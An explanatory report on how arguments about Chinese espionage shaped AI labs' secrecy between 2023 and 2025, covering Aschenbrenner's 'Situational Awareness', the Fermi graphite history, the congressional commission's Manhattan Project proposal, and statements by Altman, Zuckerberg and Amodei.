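People in this period used the word "secrets" for weights, chip designs and research ideas alike, which blurred the difference between preventing theft and publishing less. A paper on training methods may help a competitor train its own model, but it doesn't give anyone the lab's weights, and a lab that publishes nothing can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

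RAND's summaries of the five levels list dozens of security measures, but none involves publishing less research. The closest is an SL4 measure under which a lab identifies sensitive details of its system for protecting the weights. Protecting weights does limit openness in other ways, since a lab cannot guard a model's weights while letting everyone download them. RAND thought decisions about releasing future models should depend on whether the models' risks justified controlling access.

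Algorithmic secrets are different because publishing a method gives it to everyone, including a foreign government that might otherwise have had to steal it. They are also hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the five-level approach to such methods, points out that they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation.

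The OpenAI intruder and Ding took design details and technical documents, and neither is known to have taken weights. The White House commitments, Anthropic's promise and RAND's first study were mainly about protecting weights. The two thefts were weak support for the view that labs should also publish less. Publishing less would not have prevented either theft, because Google was already keeping the files Ding took confidential and OpenAI had presumably not published what the intruder found in its staff forum. Someone worried about China could still have concluded that labs should publish less, and Aschenbrenner made algorithmic secrets central to an essay in June 2024.

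## "Lock down the labs": Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and its influence

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a couple of months after OpenAI fired him. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that the United States needed to build it well ahead of China. In one chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", he expanded on the warning about Chinese spies that he had sent to OpenAI's board in 2023.

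Aschenbrenner argued for secrecy on national-security grounds. He wanted labs to guard their methods because he thought the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise use them to catch up with America. But he no longer worked for a lab, and he was attacking the labs for ignoring this danger. The essay therefore shows that the argument was circulating by mid-2024, but not that any lab was withholding research for that reason.

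He also had money at stake. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the 165-page essay. Investors are more likely to back such a fund if they think AGI is close. This is a reason to check his numbers, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### Why methods need protection before weights

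Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect their model weights and their algorithmic secrets. He didn't think the weights labs had in 2024 would be much use to a thief without the algorithmic secrets, because models like GPT-4 were not powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries.

He feared a later theft, after an American lab had built a model that could do AI research by itself. China could copy the model file, run it on its own chips and use it to design better models, and the American lead would vanish. Both countries would then rush ahead and skip safety precautions, since a few months' advantage might decide who had the stronger military.

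Methods differ from model weights because a lab can use them in every model it trains afterwards. Aschenbrenner believed that labs were then inventing the techniques that would lead to AGI. They were running short of text to train on, and he expected them to overcome this with synthetic data (text that models generate) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If China obtained these techniques in 2025, better security at American labs in 2027 would not undo the loss. So he wanted methods protected against theft by states years before weights would need the same protection. He thought work on protecting weights also had to start at once, but only because secure hardware and buildings take years to develop.

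Aschenbrenner described how labs protected their methods in 2024 as dismal. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Labs kept documents on commercial online services that were easy to hack, and employees talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. A spy could look through the office windows. A Chinese company could also hire someone who knew the secrets, and friends had told him that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper. Some of this is hearsay, and he had seen only OpenAI from the inside.

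The leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances, so Aschenbrenner did not need to ask them to publish less. He joked that they were sharing their algorithms with Chinese researchers but not American ones. He complained that the secrecy of 2023 kept academics out but would not stop an intelligence agency.

He also argued that keeping a lead would help with safety, because a country one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, could spend an extra six months making sure a very powerful system was safe. Anthropic had given a similar reason for secrecy in 2023, but it worried about speeding up the whole field, whereas Aschenbrenner mainly wanted to avoid speeding up foreign rivals.

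### What a secret is worth in chips

Aschenbrenner measured the value of algorithmic secrets in computing power. In an earlier chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that better methods raised efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Each year, in other words, a lab could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power it had needed the year before. If t is the number of years, the total gain M is

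M(t) = 10^(0.5t)

which gives 10 after two years and 100 after four.

Aschenbrenner estimated that US chip controls perhaps tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese labs. At his estimated rate of progress, efficiency triples in a little under a year, so by his figures China could cancel out the controls by stealing about one year of American progress. He therefore complained that the US government was willing to cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars through chip controls while labs were letting an equally large advantage leak.

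The two advantages multiply. Suppose an American lab has a two-year lead in methods, which makes its training 10 times as efficient, and a Chinese rival pays three times as much for computing power. The American lab can then do the equivalent of 30 times as much training for the same money. If its methods leak, the advantage falls to threefold. If the chip controls end but the methods stay secret, it falls to tenfold. Secrets are worth more than chip controls only if the lead in methods is longer than about a year, and Aschenbrenner assumed that American labs would be years ahead unless someone stole their secrets.

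The rate itself is uncertain. He drew it mainly from image recognition, where efficiency had improved by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021, and data on language models was scarcer. For the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, he estimated a total gain of one to two orders of magnitude. The low end of that range is only a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, and it makes a large difference:

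| American lead in methods | Value at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Value at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times the computing power | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 10 times |

At the lower rate, it takes almost two years of secret progress to match the effect of the chip controls. Secrecy protects only the progress that rivals could not otherwise get, so the same column also applies if his higher rate is right but half of the progress reaches China anyway, because labs publish it or Chinese engineers work it out themselves.

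But some discoveries may be worth more than any multiplier suggests. Aschenbrenner thought a lab without the next set of techniques would get stuck when it ran out of data, no matter how many chips it had. If he was right, the table understates the value of those secrets.

### The 10% slowdown

Security slows research, and Aschenbrenner considered a case in which it slows a lab by 10%. A lab that accepted this slowdown alone might fall behind its American competitors, so each lab has a commercial reason to avoid it. If all of them accepted it together, none would fall behind the others and the country would keep its lead over China. He called this a tragedy of the commons. In 2023, competition had given labs a reason to keep their methods secret, but in this case it also discourages them from protecting those secrets well.

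A 10% slowdown would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from 3.2 times to 2.8 times, and the four-year gain from 100 times to 63 times. Aschenbrenner thought America would obviously be better off keeping 90% of its progress as a national edge than losing the whole edge to Chinese theft.

That comparison is too favourable to him, since it assumes that everything leaks without the new measures and nothing leaks with them. Suppose instead that half of the progress would leak under existing security, and that stricter measures would reduce this to a quarter. With a 10% slowdown, the country keeps three quarters of 90%, or about 68%, of the progress it would have made at full speed, which is still more than the 50% it would keep under existing security. With a 40% slowdown it keeps only 45%, so the measures do more harm than good.

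The case depends on how much security slows research, and Aschenbrenner offered his 10% figure only as an illustration. Some of his proposals seem unlikely to slow research much. He wanted labs to start by copying secretive trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He also thought that only a few dozen people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely.

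Aschenbrenner's measures for stopping a determined state were much harsher. He wanted the data centres that train models, and those that run finished ones, to have no outside connection and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would work in sealed rooms like those governments use for classified material. They would need security clearances, be constantly monitored and have less freedom to quit, and more than one person would have to approve any code before it ran. It is hard to believe that all this would slow research by only a tenth. Aschenbrenner argued that the government would eventually impose such measures anyway, and that labs would suffer less if they introduced them gradually.

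Aschenbrenner did not think companies could protect their model weights alone. An unnamed security expert had estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the probability below 10% would take something close to a government project. A government can vet people more intrusively than an employer can, and it can threaten leakers with prison.

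This would also change who decides what to publish. OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-4's design and could have changed its mind. A researcher with a security clearance, working on a project the government treats as a defence secret, needs official permission to publish. Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security would slow labs down but did not discuss what outside researchers would lose, although this had been the critics' main complaint about GPT-4.

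### Fermi's graphite

Aschenbrenner supported his case with a story from the history of nuclear physics. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing work on fission so that Nazi Germany could not use it. Most resisted because secrecy went against their habits as scientists. When Enrico Fermi finished measuring how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed.

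The result mattered because a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Graphite and heavy water were the main candidates. In early 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from his measurements that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the Germans turned to heavy water instead. In Aschenbrenner's telling, Bothe had made an error that he would have caught if Fermi had published, and the switch to heavy water doomed the German bomb project.

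This is a better precedent for withholding research than either of the AI thefts of 2022 and 2023, because Szilard was asking a scientist not to publish. But Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute how the story ends. For *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), they translated 13 German texts, all but one from the war years, and recalculated the measurements with modern data.

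Physicists express absorption as a cross section, an area representing how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron, measured here in millibarns. A German calculation had found that a graphite reactor could work only if this value was 7.8 or lower. Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. After subtracting what he took to be the effect of impurities, he got 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. Fermi's team had found 3.0, close to the modern figure of 3.15, but Park and colleagues think the team came so close almost certainly by mistake. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

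Bothe did overestimate neutron absorption. Much of the gap came from boron in his graphite, a strong neutron absorber that he had wrongly ruled out. But the graphite was also poor. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put its absorption at 7.7, just below the German limit, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites they examined. A reactor built from the German material would have been impractically large.

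German scientists also found the boron without Fermi's help: Wilhelm Hanle detected it within months of Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample had been impure but judged that making purer carbon was "practically impossible". Good graphite requires very pure petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany had imported it from America until January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind. The Americans succeeded largely because they found exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania.

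Much of the popular version comes from Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German project, who blamed Bothe after the war. Park and colleagues note that the historian Mark Walker had already warned against accepting Heisenberg's claims uncritically. They also quote Richard Rhodes, whose history of the bomb was Aschenbrenner's source. Rhodes was more cautious than Aschenbrenner, saying only that the graphite measurement "may have diverted" the German programme.

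Fermi's silence probably still made the German physicists' work harder. Two physicists at Cambridge had overestimated graphite's absorption much as Bothe did, but their side could check their work against Fermi's. If Bothe had seen a figure of 3.0 in print, he would have had a strong reason to suspect his sample. But the documents don't support the claim that the secrecy decided the outcome, because knowing the right number would not have given Germany the coke it needed.

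Secrecy within the German project may even have hurt it. The army shared reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly, though Park and colleagues don't say the rule was the reason. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to restrict information in the same way, which could keep someone who has made a mistake from hearing from the person who could correct it.

### Did the breakthroughs leak?

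Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He did not explain how anyone could check this. It would be hard to check because labs may not know what spies have taken, or may prefer not to say.

Chinese labs kept up better than Aschenbrenner had expected they could without theft. Late in 2024, for example, DeepSeek reproduced key parts of OpenAI's newest model about two months after its release. At the rate of progress he estimated, a two-month lead in methods is worth about 1.2 times the computing power, far less than the 10 to 100 times he thought American secrets could be worth.

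Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default, so if China is close behind, someone who shares his assumptions will conclude that it must have stolen something. But if capable engineers with enough chips can usually work out a method once they know that it works, China would have kept up without any spies.

Aschenbrenner's own historical example shows how easily that can happen. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe burned samples of graphite and tested the ash for impurities within two weeks of each other. Both found less than half of the absorption they expected. In each country one physicist, Szilard in America and Hanle in Germany, suggested that boron had escaped during burning, and a colleague had reasons to doubt it. The two teams were then keeping their work secret from each other. An observer who knew only how closely the results matched might well have suspected a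 spy.

Open publication also explains some of the catch-up. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that until a couple of years earlier, labs had published nearly everything, including the Transformer design and the rules for balancing a model's size against its training data. He thought this was why companies with enough money could all build fairly good models. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, raised the possibility that a developer could also learn a rival's methods partly from the outputs of the rival's product.

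There is little direct evidence of a leak during those two years. Linwei Ding's theft of Google's files, which Aschenbrenner cited, took place in 2022 and 2023. In August 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wrote in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, citing a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including weights. Arnold describes weaknesses that a spy could use but does not identify a breakthrough that a spy stole.

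Distinguishing between the explanations would require more specific evidence, such as a Chinese system containing an unpublished American method down to its arbitrary details, or records of the experiments that led a Chinese team to the method independently. China's progress doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was right about the leak, though he may have been.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its top recommendation. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners approved their annual report unanimously, according to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

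The commission asked for money and priority. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project and its secret laboratories, it did not ask labs to publish less or guard their weights. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that the project received national priority. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. A priority rating was also decisive in the graphite story. Once American physicists knew which coke they needed, they used the highest wartime rating to take over a manufacturer's production.

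Another of the commission's recommendations does concern secrecy. The commission wanted Congress to bar China-based investors from board seats and information rights at American companies in strategic technologies, partly to reduce corporate espionage. This would withhold information from those investors for national-security reasons, but it would not affect what a lab tells the public.

The public evidence linking Aschenbrenner's essay to the commission's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project is mostly that the essay came first. Many people in Washington had read it, Ivanka Trump had promoted it on social media, and Aschenbrenner too had compared AGI with the atomic bomb. The commission's chapter on the subject, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), attributes its contents to a hearing, consultations with experts and open-source research. The hearing, *Current and Emerging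 Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), took place on February 1, four months before the essay came out, and Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave an opening statement there. The commission was therefore already concerned about Chinese AI. The essay could have reached it through the experts or the open-source research, and may have suggested the focus on AGI, but a commission studying China and new technology could also have thought of a Manhattan Project by itself.

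The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the proposal on the day it came out, arguing that China hawks were manufacturing the race they claimed to be responding to. Helberg had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America build it. The chapter's key findings describe China's heavy investment in AI and its military uses but don't mention AGI, which supports Lovely's point.

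Lovely also looked at China's public plan of 2017, which aimed for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its targets for the size of the industry were not far above ordinary market forecasts, so it looked to Lovely like normal industrial policy. Lovely compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

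Lovely's evidence has limits. As one reader objected, a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024. Lovely agreed that official statements deserve some scepticism, but replied that if a commission with this brief could not find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that was fairly good evidence that there wasn't one. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the commission may not have looked very hard. Lovely had pointed out that its report repeatedly mentioned a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

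Aschenbrenner had conceded much of Lovely's point about China. He wrote that the Communist Party had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was not yet spying as hard as it could, and he saw this as a chance to improve security before that changed. But if China was not yet racing, a widely read argument that AGI would decide the next world war, followed by an official call for a crash programme, could well prompt it to start. Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that China would notice AGI's importance anyway once the models became powerful enough. Their main disagreement is over whether China would have raced without the American alarm, and neither could show which was true.

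This criticism weakens the commission's proposal more than it weakens the case for better security. A lab has good reasons to protect its weights from criminals and ordinary industrial spies even if the Chinese government has no interest in AGI.

### How far the argument spread

Firmer evidence of the essay's influence came in March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cited it, though in disagreement. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They listed Aschenbrenner among analysts who had made "aggressive calls" for one side to gain a monopoly on power through superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything.

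"Superintelligence Strategy" rejected the commission's project for the same reason. It argued that China would not wait for the United States to build a system that could dominate it, and could sabotage the project with hackers, disloyal employees or missiles. The paper called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It described the American project as a compound in the desert, easily visible to satellites. The commission had not proposed such a compound, which is closer to the security measures in Aschenbrenner's essay.

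Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with Aschenbrenner even more sharply about secrecy. They thought it implausible that a lab could keep its information safe from a superpower. Trying could take years and would drive out many researchers, since a double-digit percentage of those at most leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also argued that some spying helps keep the peace, because a government that can see what its rival is building can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service and is less likely to attack the wrong one. If they are right, making American labs opaque to China, as Aschenbrenner wanted, could frighten China into sabotage.

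They did want labs to protect both weights and research ideas, with measures as simple as closing the blinds during company presentations. But the standard they set was security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. If a model could help make biological weapons, they thought publishing its weights might be far worse than China stealing them, because publication would let terrorists use the model too. So their main reason for withholding weights was to prevent misuse, although they wrote throughout in the language of national security.

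The theft that Aschenbrenner feared most is part of the plot of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. According to a summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI systems begin to speed up AI research in 2027, China then steals the weights of the leading American model and stays almost level, and an arms race follows. The authors considered having China steal later models as well, but settled on one theft, partly because they thought the American company and government could quickly make a second one much harder.

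Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher, which is a possible personal link but weak evidence about where the plot came from. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that he had predicted sweeping controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so he was thinking about AI and geopolitics long before the essay. RAND's study of how to steal weights had also been available for almost a year. And the fictional spies take weights, whereas Aschenbrenner's most urgent worry in 2024 was the theft of methods. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, repeats the theft and places Chinese spies inside every leading American AGI company. The repetition may make such a theft feel inevitable to readers, but it adds no evidence that one will happen.

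Arnold's article of August 2025 is closer to Aschenbrenner's position. Arnold wanted the government to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. The article does not name Aschenbrenner, but it quotes the phrase "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", which "Lock Down the Labs" quotes from the investor Marc Andreessen. Arnold could have found it in the essay or in Andreessen's original statement. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Arnold combined secrecy with disclosure, proposing that developers of moderately risky models be open about safety while the state enforced secrecy around their weights and new algorithms.

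Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted the goal of American leadership but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model for it. They preferred the Apollo programme, which had involved the whole of society.

By September 2025, the essay had become a standard reference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly cites it for what the survey calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. The survey also cites *Superintelligence Strategy* for parts of this doctrine, although that paper warns against acting on it. These citations are good evidence that people who wrote about AI strategy knew Aschenbrenner's argument, but they don't show how many agreed with it or whether it persuaded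 anyone who ran a lab.

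## What lab chiefs wrote about China and secrecy, 2023 to 2025

Aschenbrenner could write freely about China because he no longer worked for a lab. Lab chiefs had to consider customers, investors and governments. Their public position on China changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025, but they wrote mostly about chips, data centres and hackers, and rarely gave China as a reason to tell the public less.

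### Altman in Beijing, then in Washington

On June 10, 2023, less than a month after his Senate testimony, Sam Altman spoke by video link to an AI conference in Beijing. He said that China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that solving alignment, or getting advanced AI to do what people intend, would take the best minds from everywhere. The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023) reports that he wanted China to play a key role in developing safety rules. TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* quotes his hope that Chinese researchers would "make great contributions here".

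The conference's host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a non-profit backed by China's science ministry and Beijing's city government. Microsoft's president had named it as one of three leaders in AI innovation, so Altman was addressing a competitor as well as an academic audience. In the remarks that the press reported, he did not name an adversary or anything that needed protecting from China. He said that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models to help with safety, but did not say when or which ones. Three months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had predicted that open-sourcing AI would soon look obviously unwise.

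Altman's speech shows that in 2023 he was willing to publicly describe Chinese researchers as colleagues on safety. It is limited evidence of what he privately thought, because speakers at a Beijing conference are likely to be polite about China and he was on a world tour to promote international rules for AI.

By July 2024, Sam Altman was describing China as an opponent. In a Washington Post article about who would control AI, he wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the technology's benefits or authoritarian governments would use it to tighten their hold on power. "There is no third option," he wrote. Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* that Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Altman warned that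 if authoritarian governments took the lead, they could build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data.

Altman proposed a coalition led by the United States. To stay ahead, it would need strong security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. Only the security and export proposals have much to do with secrecy. Altman wanted rules about which chips, training data and code companies could keep in data centres abroad, and he thought some of this material was "so sensitive that it may need to remain in the United States". Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, quotes this passage in a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

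Altman cited the contest with authoritarian states as a reason to keep data and code out of certain places, which is a national-security rationale for withholding something. But he was writing about where companies store such material, and he did not call for labs to publish less. OpenAI had already withheld the training data of GPT-2 in 2019 and of GPT-4 in 2023 for other reasons, so by 2024 he was adding China as a further reason to guard material that the public had never seen.

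Some readers thought the article was mainly about money. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media for *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to position the AI industry as a "national champion" that deserved subsidies, as every new technology sector does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complained that Altman worried about hackers stealing OpenAI's training data but ignored the writers and artists from whom, in her view, such companies had stolen it. Secrecy about training data also protects a company from the people whose work is in it.

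Bade's explanation is plausible, but Altman also had a more immediate reason to write about security. That same month, the public learned of the 2023 breach at OpenAI. A few weeks before the article, OpenAI had announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, would join its board's new safety and security committee.

Altman kept part of his 2023 position. Chavez notes that he still wanted to work with China on reducing catastrophic risks, since the country was too large and influential to leave out. But he now also wanted to keep the most advanced AI away from China.

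### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter on open-source AI in the same month. He also wanted America to stay ahead of China, but he rejected the argument that companies had to close their models to keep them from China. Closing them, he wrote, "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies".

Chavez reads Zuckerberg as assuming that Chinese actors were already inside American systems. If so, withholding a model's weights keeps them from other Americans and from allies, but not from China. Zuckerberg thought America's advantage came from decentralised and open innovation. On that view, closing the models would slow the United States more than China. He recommended an open ecosystem in which leading companies worked closely with the US government and its allies to let them use each advance first.

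Altman and Zuckerberg disagreed mainly about whether a lab can stop Chinese spies. Altman thought the United States and its allies could still protect their systems. Zuckerberg's doubt that labs can stop them has some support, because RAND had judged two months earlier that no lab could yet withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states.

Zuckerberg's argument about theft isn't enough to support his conclusion. Publishing a model's weights guarantees China access on the first day, while theft takes time and may fail. A Chinese company would also find it harder to build a business openly on a stolen model than on one it had downloaded legally. If a model stays competitive for six months and spies need three months to steal it, withholding the weights would deny China half of the model's useful life. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm to American researchers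 and start-ups is a harder question, which the argument about theft doesn't settle.

It also doesn't cover criminals and terrorists, who are less able than a government to steal weights but can download published ones just as easily. Zuckerberg addressed that danger separately. He pointed to the history of open-source software, where outside scrutiny helps to find and fix faults, and argued that large institutions with more computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check.

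Both men's views on security suited their businesses, as Chavez points out. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has to protect them to make money. Meta mainly uses AI in its own products, so it could give its weights away at little cost. It also does not want to depend on a supplier or see one become powerful enough to threaten its advertising business. Each man would have had a commercial reason for his policy even if China had no AI industry, though this doesn't show that either was insincere.

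Meta's openness also had limits. Chavez observes that Zuckerberg promised open release, not open development, and did not specify how open any particular model would be. A company can publish a model's weights and still withhold its training data and methods. In July 2025 Zuckerberg narrowed the promise further, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reports that his reason was the risks of superintelligence.

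### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote more about China than any other lab chief. He set out his basic strategy in October 2024 in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about how AI could benefit fields such as medicine and economic development. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support.

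The adversaries in this plan are authoritarian states, and the coalition has to protect its hardware supply. Amodei gave no reason in the plan to publish less research. A country can hold a lead in chips while its scientists publish everything they know, although the lead would then be smaller.

The physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's worry in March 2023 that competition between "corporations or nations" would lead them to deploy untrustworthy systems. Amodei could reply, as Aschenbrenner had argued, that a coalition with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. But that is true only if its adversaries fall behind, and if they keep up, the coalition will have joined the race that Anthropic feared.

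### DeepSeek and the value of a method

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls on chips mattered more after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, though many commentators had concluded that the controls had failed. His argument required him to explain the value of a better method, which brought him close to arguing for secrecy, but he did not do so.

Amodei began with the rule that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. A better method, which he called a compute multiplier, shifts this whole curve. With a multiplier of 2, a lab can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one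 of about 2, and once in a while finds a very large one of about 10. He guessed that the cost of a given quality of model was falling about fourfold a year overall, a little faster than Aschenbrenner's estimate for methods alone.

DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at about $6 million. Amodei did not find this very surprising. He expected an ordinary year of progress to cut the cost of training a model by up to a factor of 4. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the leading American models, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of 2 in training cost. Together, these factors meant that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, even without a breakthrough.

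To check this, a reader needs to know what the American models cost. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best-known model at the time, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that he would not give an exact number. The trend predicts a cost one-eighth of Sonnet's, so DeepSeek's $6 million matches the trend if Sonnet cost $48 million, beats it if Sonnet cost more, and falls short if Sonnet cost less. Amodei suspected that DeepSeek did worse than the trend, and he was probably right, since "a few" tens of millions suggests a figure below $48 million. But he was asking readers to trust him on a point he could have proved. He gave no reason for withholding the number. The most likely reason is commercial, since the number would show rivals how efficiently Anthropic trains its models.

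Amodei described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He thought the danger was that they answered to an authoritarian government, which might turn AI to military use faster than the United States could. He also wrote that he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. He argued that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. He considered well-enforced export controls the only way to keep China from getting the chips.

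Compute multipliers could equally support a case for guarding methods. As in Aschenbrenner's calculation, a lead in methods multiplies a lead in chips, so leaking a method worth a factor of 10 would cut the American advantage tenfold. Amodei wrote about chips but did not make this case for methods. He expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt whatever was new in DeepSeek's engineering, which suggests he thought such ideas would spread anyway. He also took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of Western models.

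### Secrets in a few lines of code

Two months later, in March 2025, Amodei did bring up methods. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, he made his remark about $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code. CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* contains the full exchange. He was going through the AI policy recommendations Anthropic had just sent the White House, three of which concerned security. The first was export controls, which he called the most important policy for American national security in any field. The second was government testing of whether models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, and the third concerned industrial espionage.

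Amodei said that training runs were starting to cost $1 billion, which makes the sum of $100 million less surprising. A method that cuts that cost by a tenth saves $100 million the first time a lab uses it, and the method may be a small change in the training code. Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets and said "they may be succeeding", but he did not describe any actual theft.

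This is the clearest statement by a serving lab chief in these years that a lab should keep its algorithmic secrets from China for the sake of national security. But Amodei asked for the government's help against theft and announced no change in what Anthropic published. By March 2023, Anthropic had already stopped publishing most of its research on making models more capable, and its stated reason then was to avoid speeding up the whole field. The practice seems to have stayed the same, though the reason Amodei gave in Washington was new.

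He also told the audience that Anthropic publishes all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because he regards this work as a public good. He added that it had had no commercial value for roughly its first four years. A company that cared only about profit could have made much the same choice about what to publish and what to keep secret, though Anthropic's decision to publish Constitutional AI is some evidence that it had other motives.

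Later in the talk someone asked what would happen when labs ran out of data. Amodei replied, "without being too specific", that models could learn from their own reasoning. He said this had so far been done mainly in mathematics and programming, and that extending it to other tasks would not be terribly difficult. He didn't mention China or competitors as the reason for his vagueness, even though he was speaking to foreign-policy experts. Lab chiefs routinely withhold such details and don't have to decide whom they are hiding them from.

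He was much less hopeful about cooperation than Altman had been in Beijing. He supported talks between the two governments but did not expect either to slow down, because the technology had so much military and economic value. He thought they might cooperate in a limited way on the danger of AI systems acting against human interests, particularly if strong evidence of it appeared.

### Google's essay on democracies

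In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and human rights. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wanted companies and governments that share these values to work together on AI that supports national security. The essay does not name any country as the adversary.

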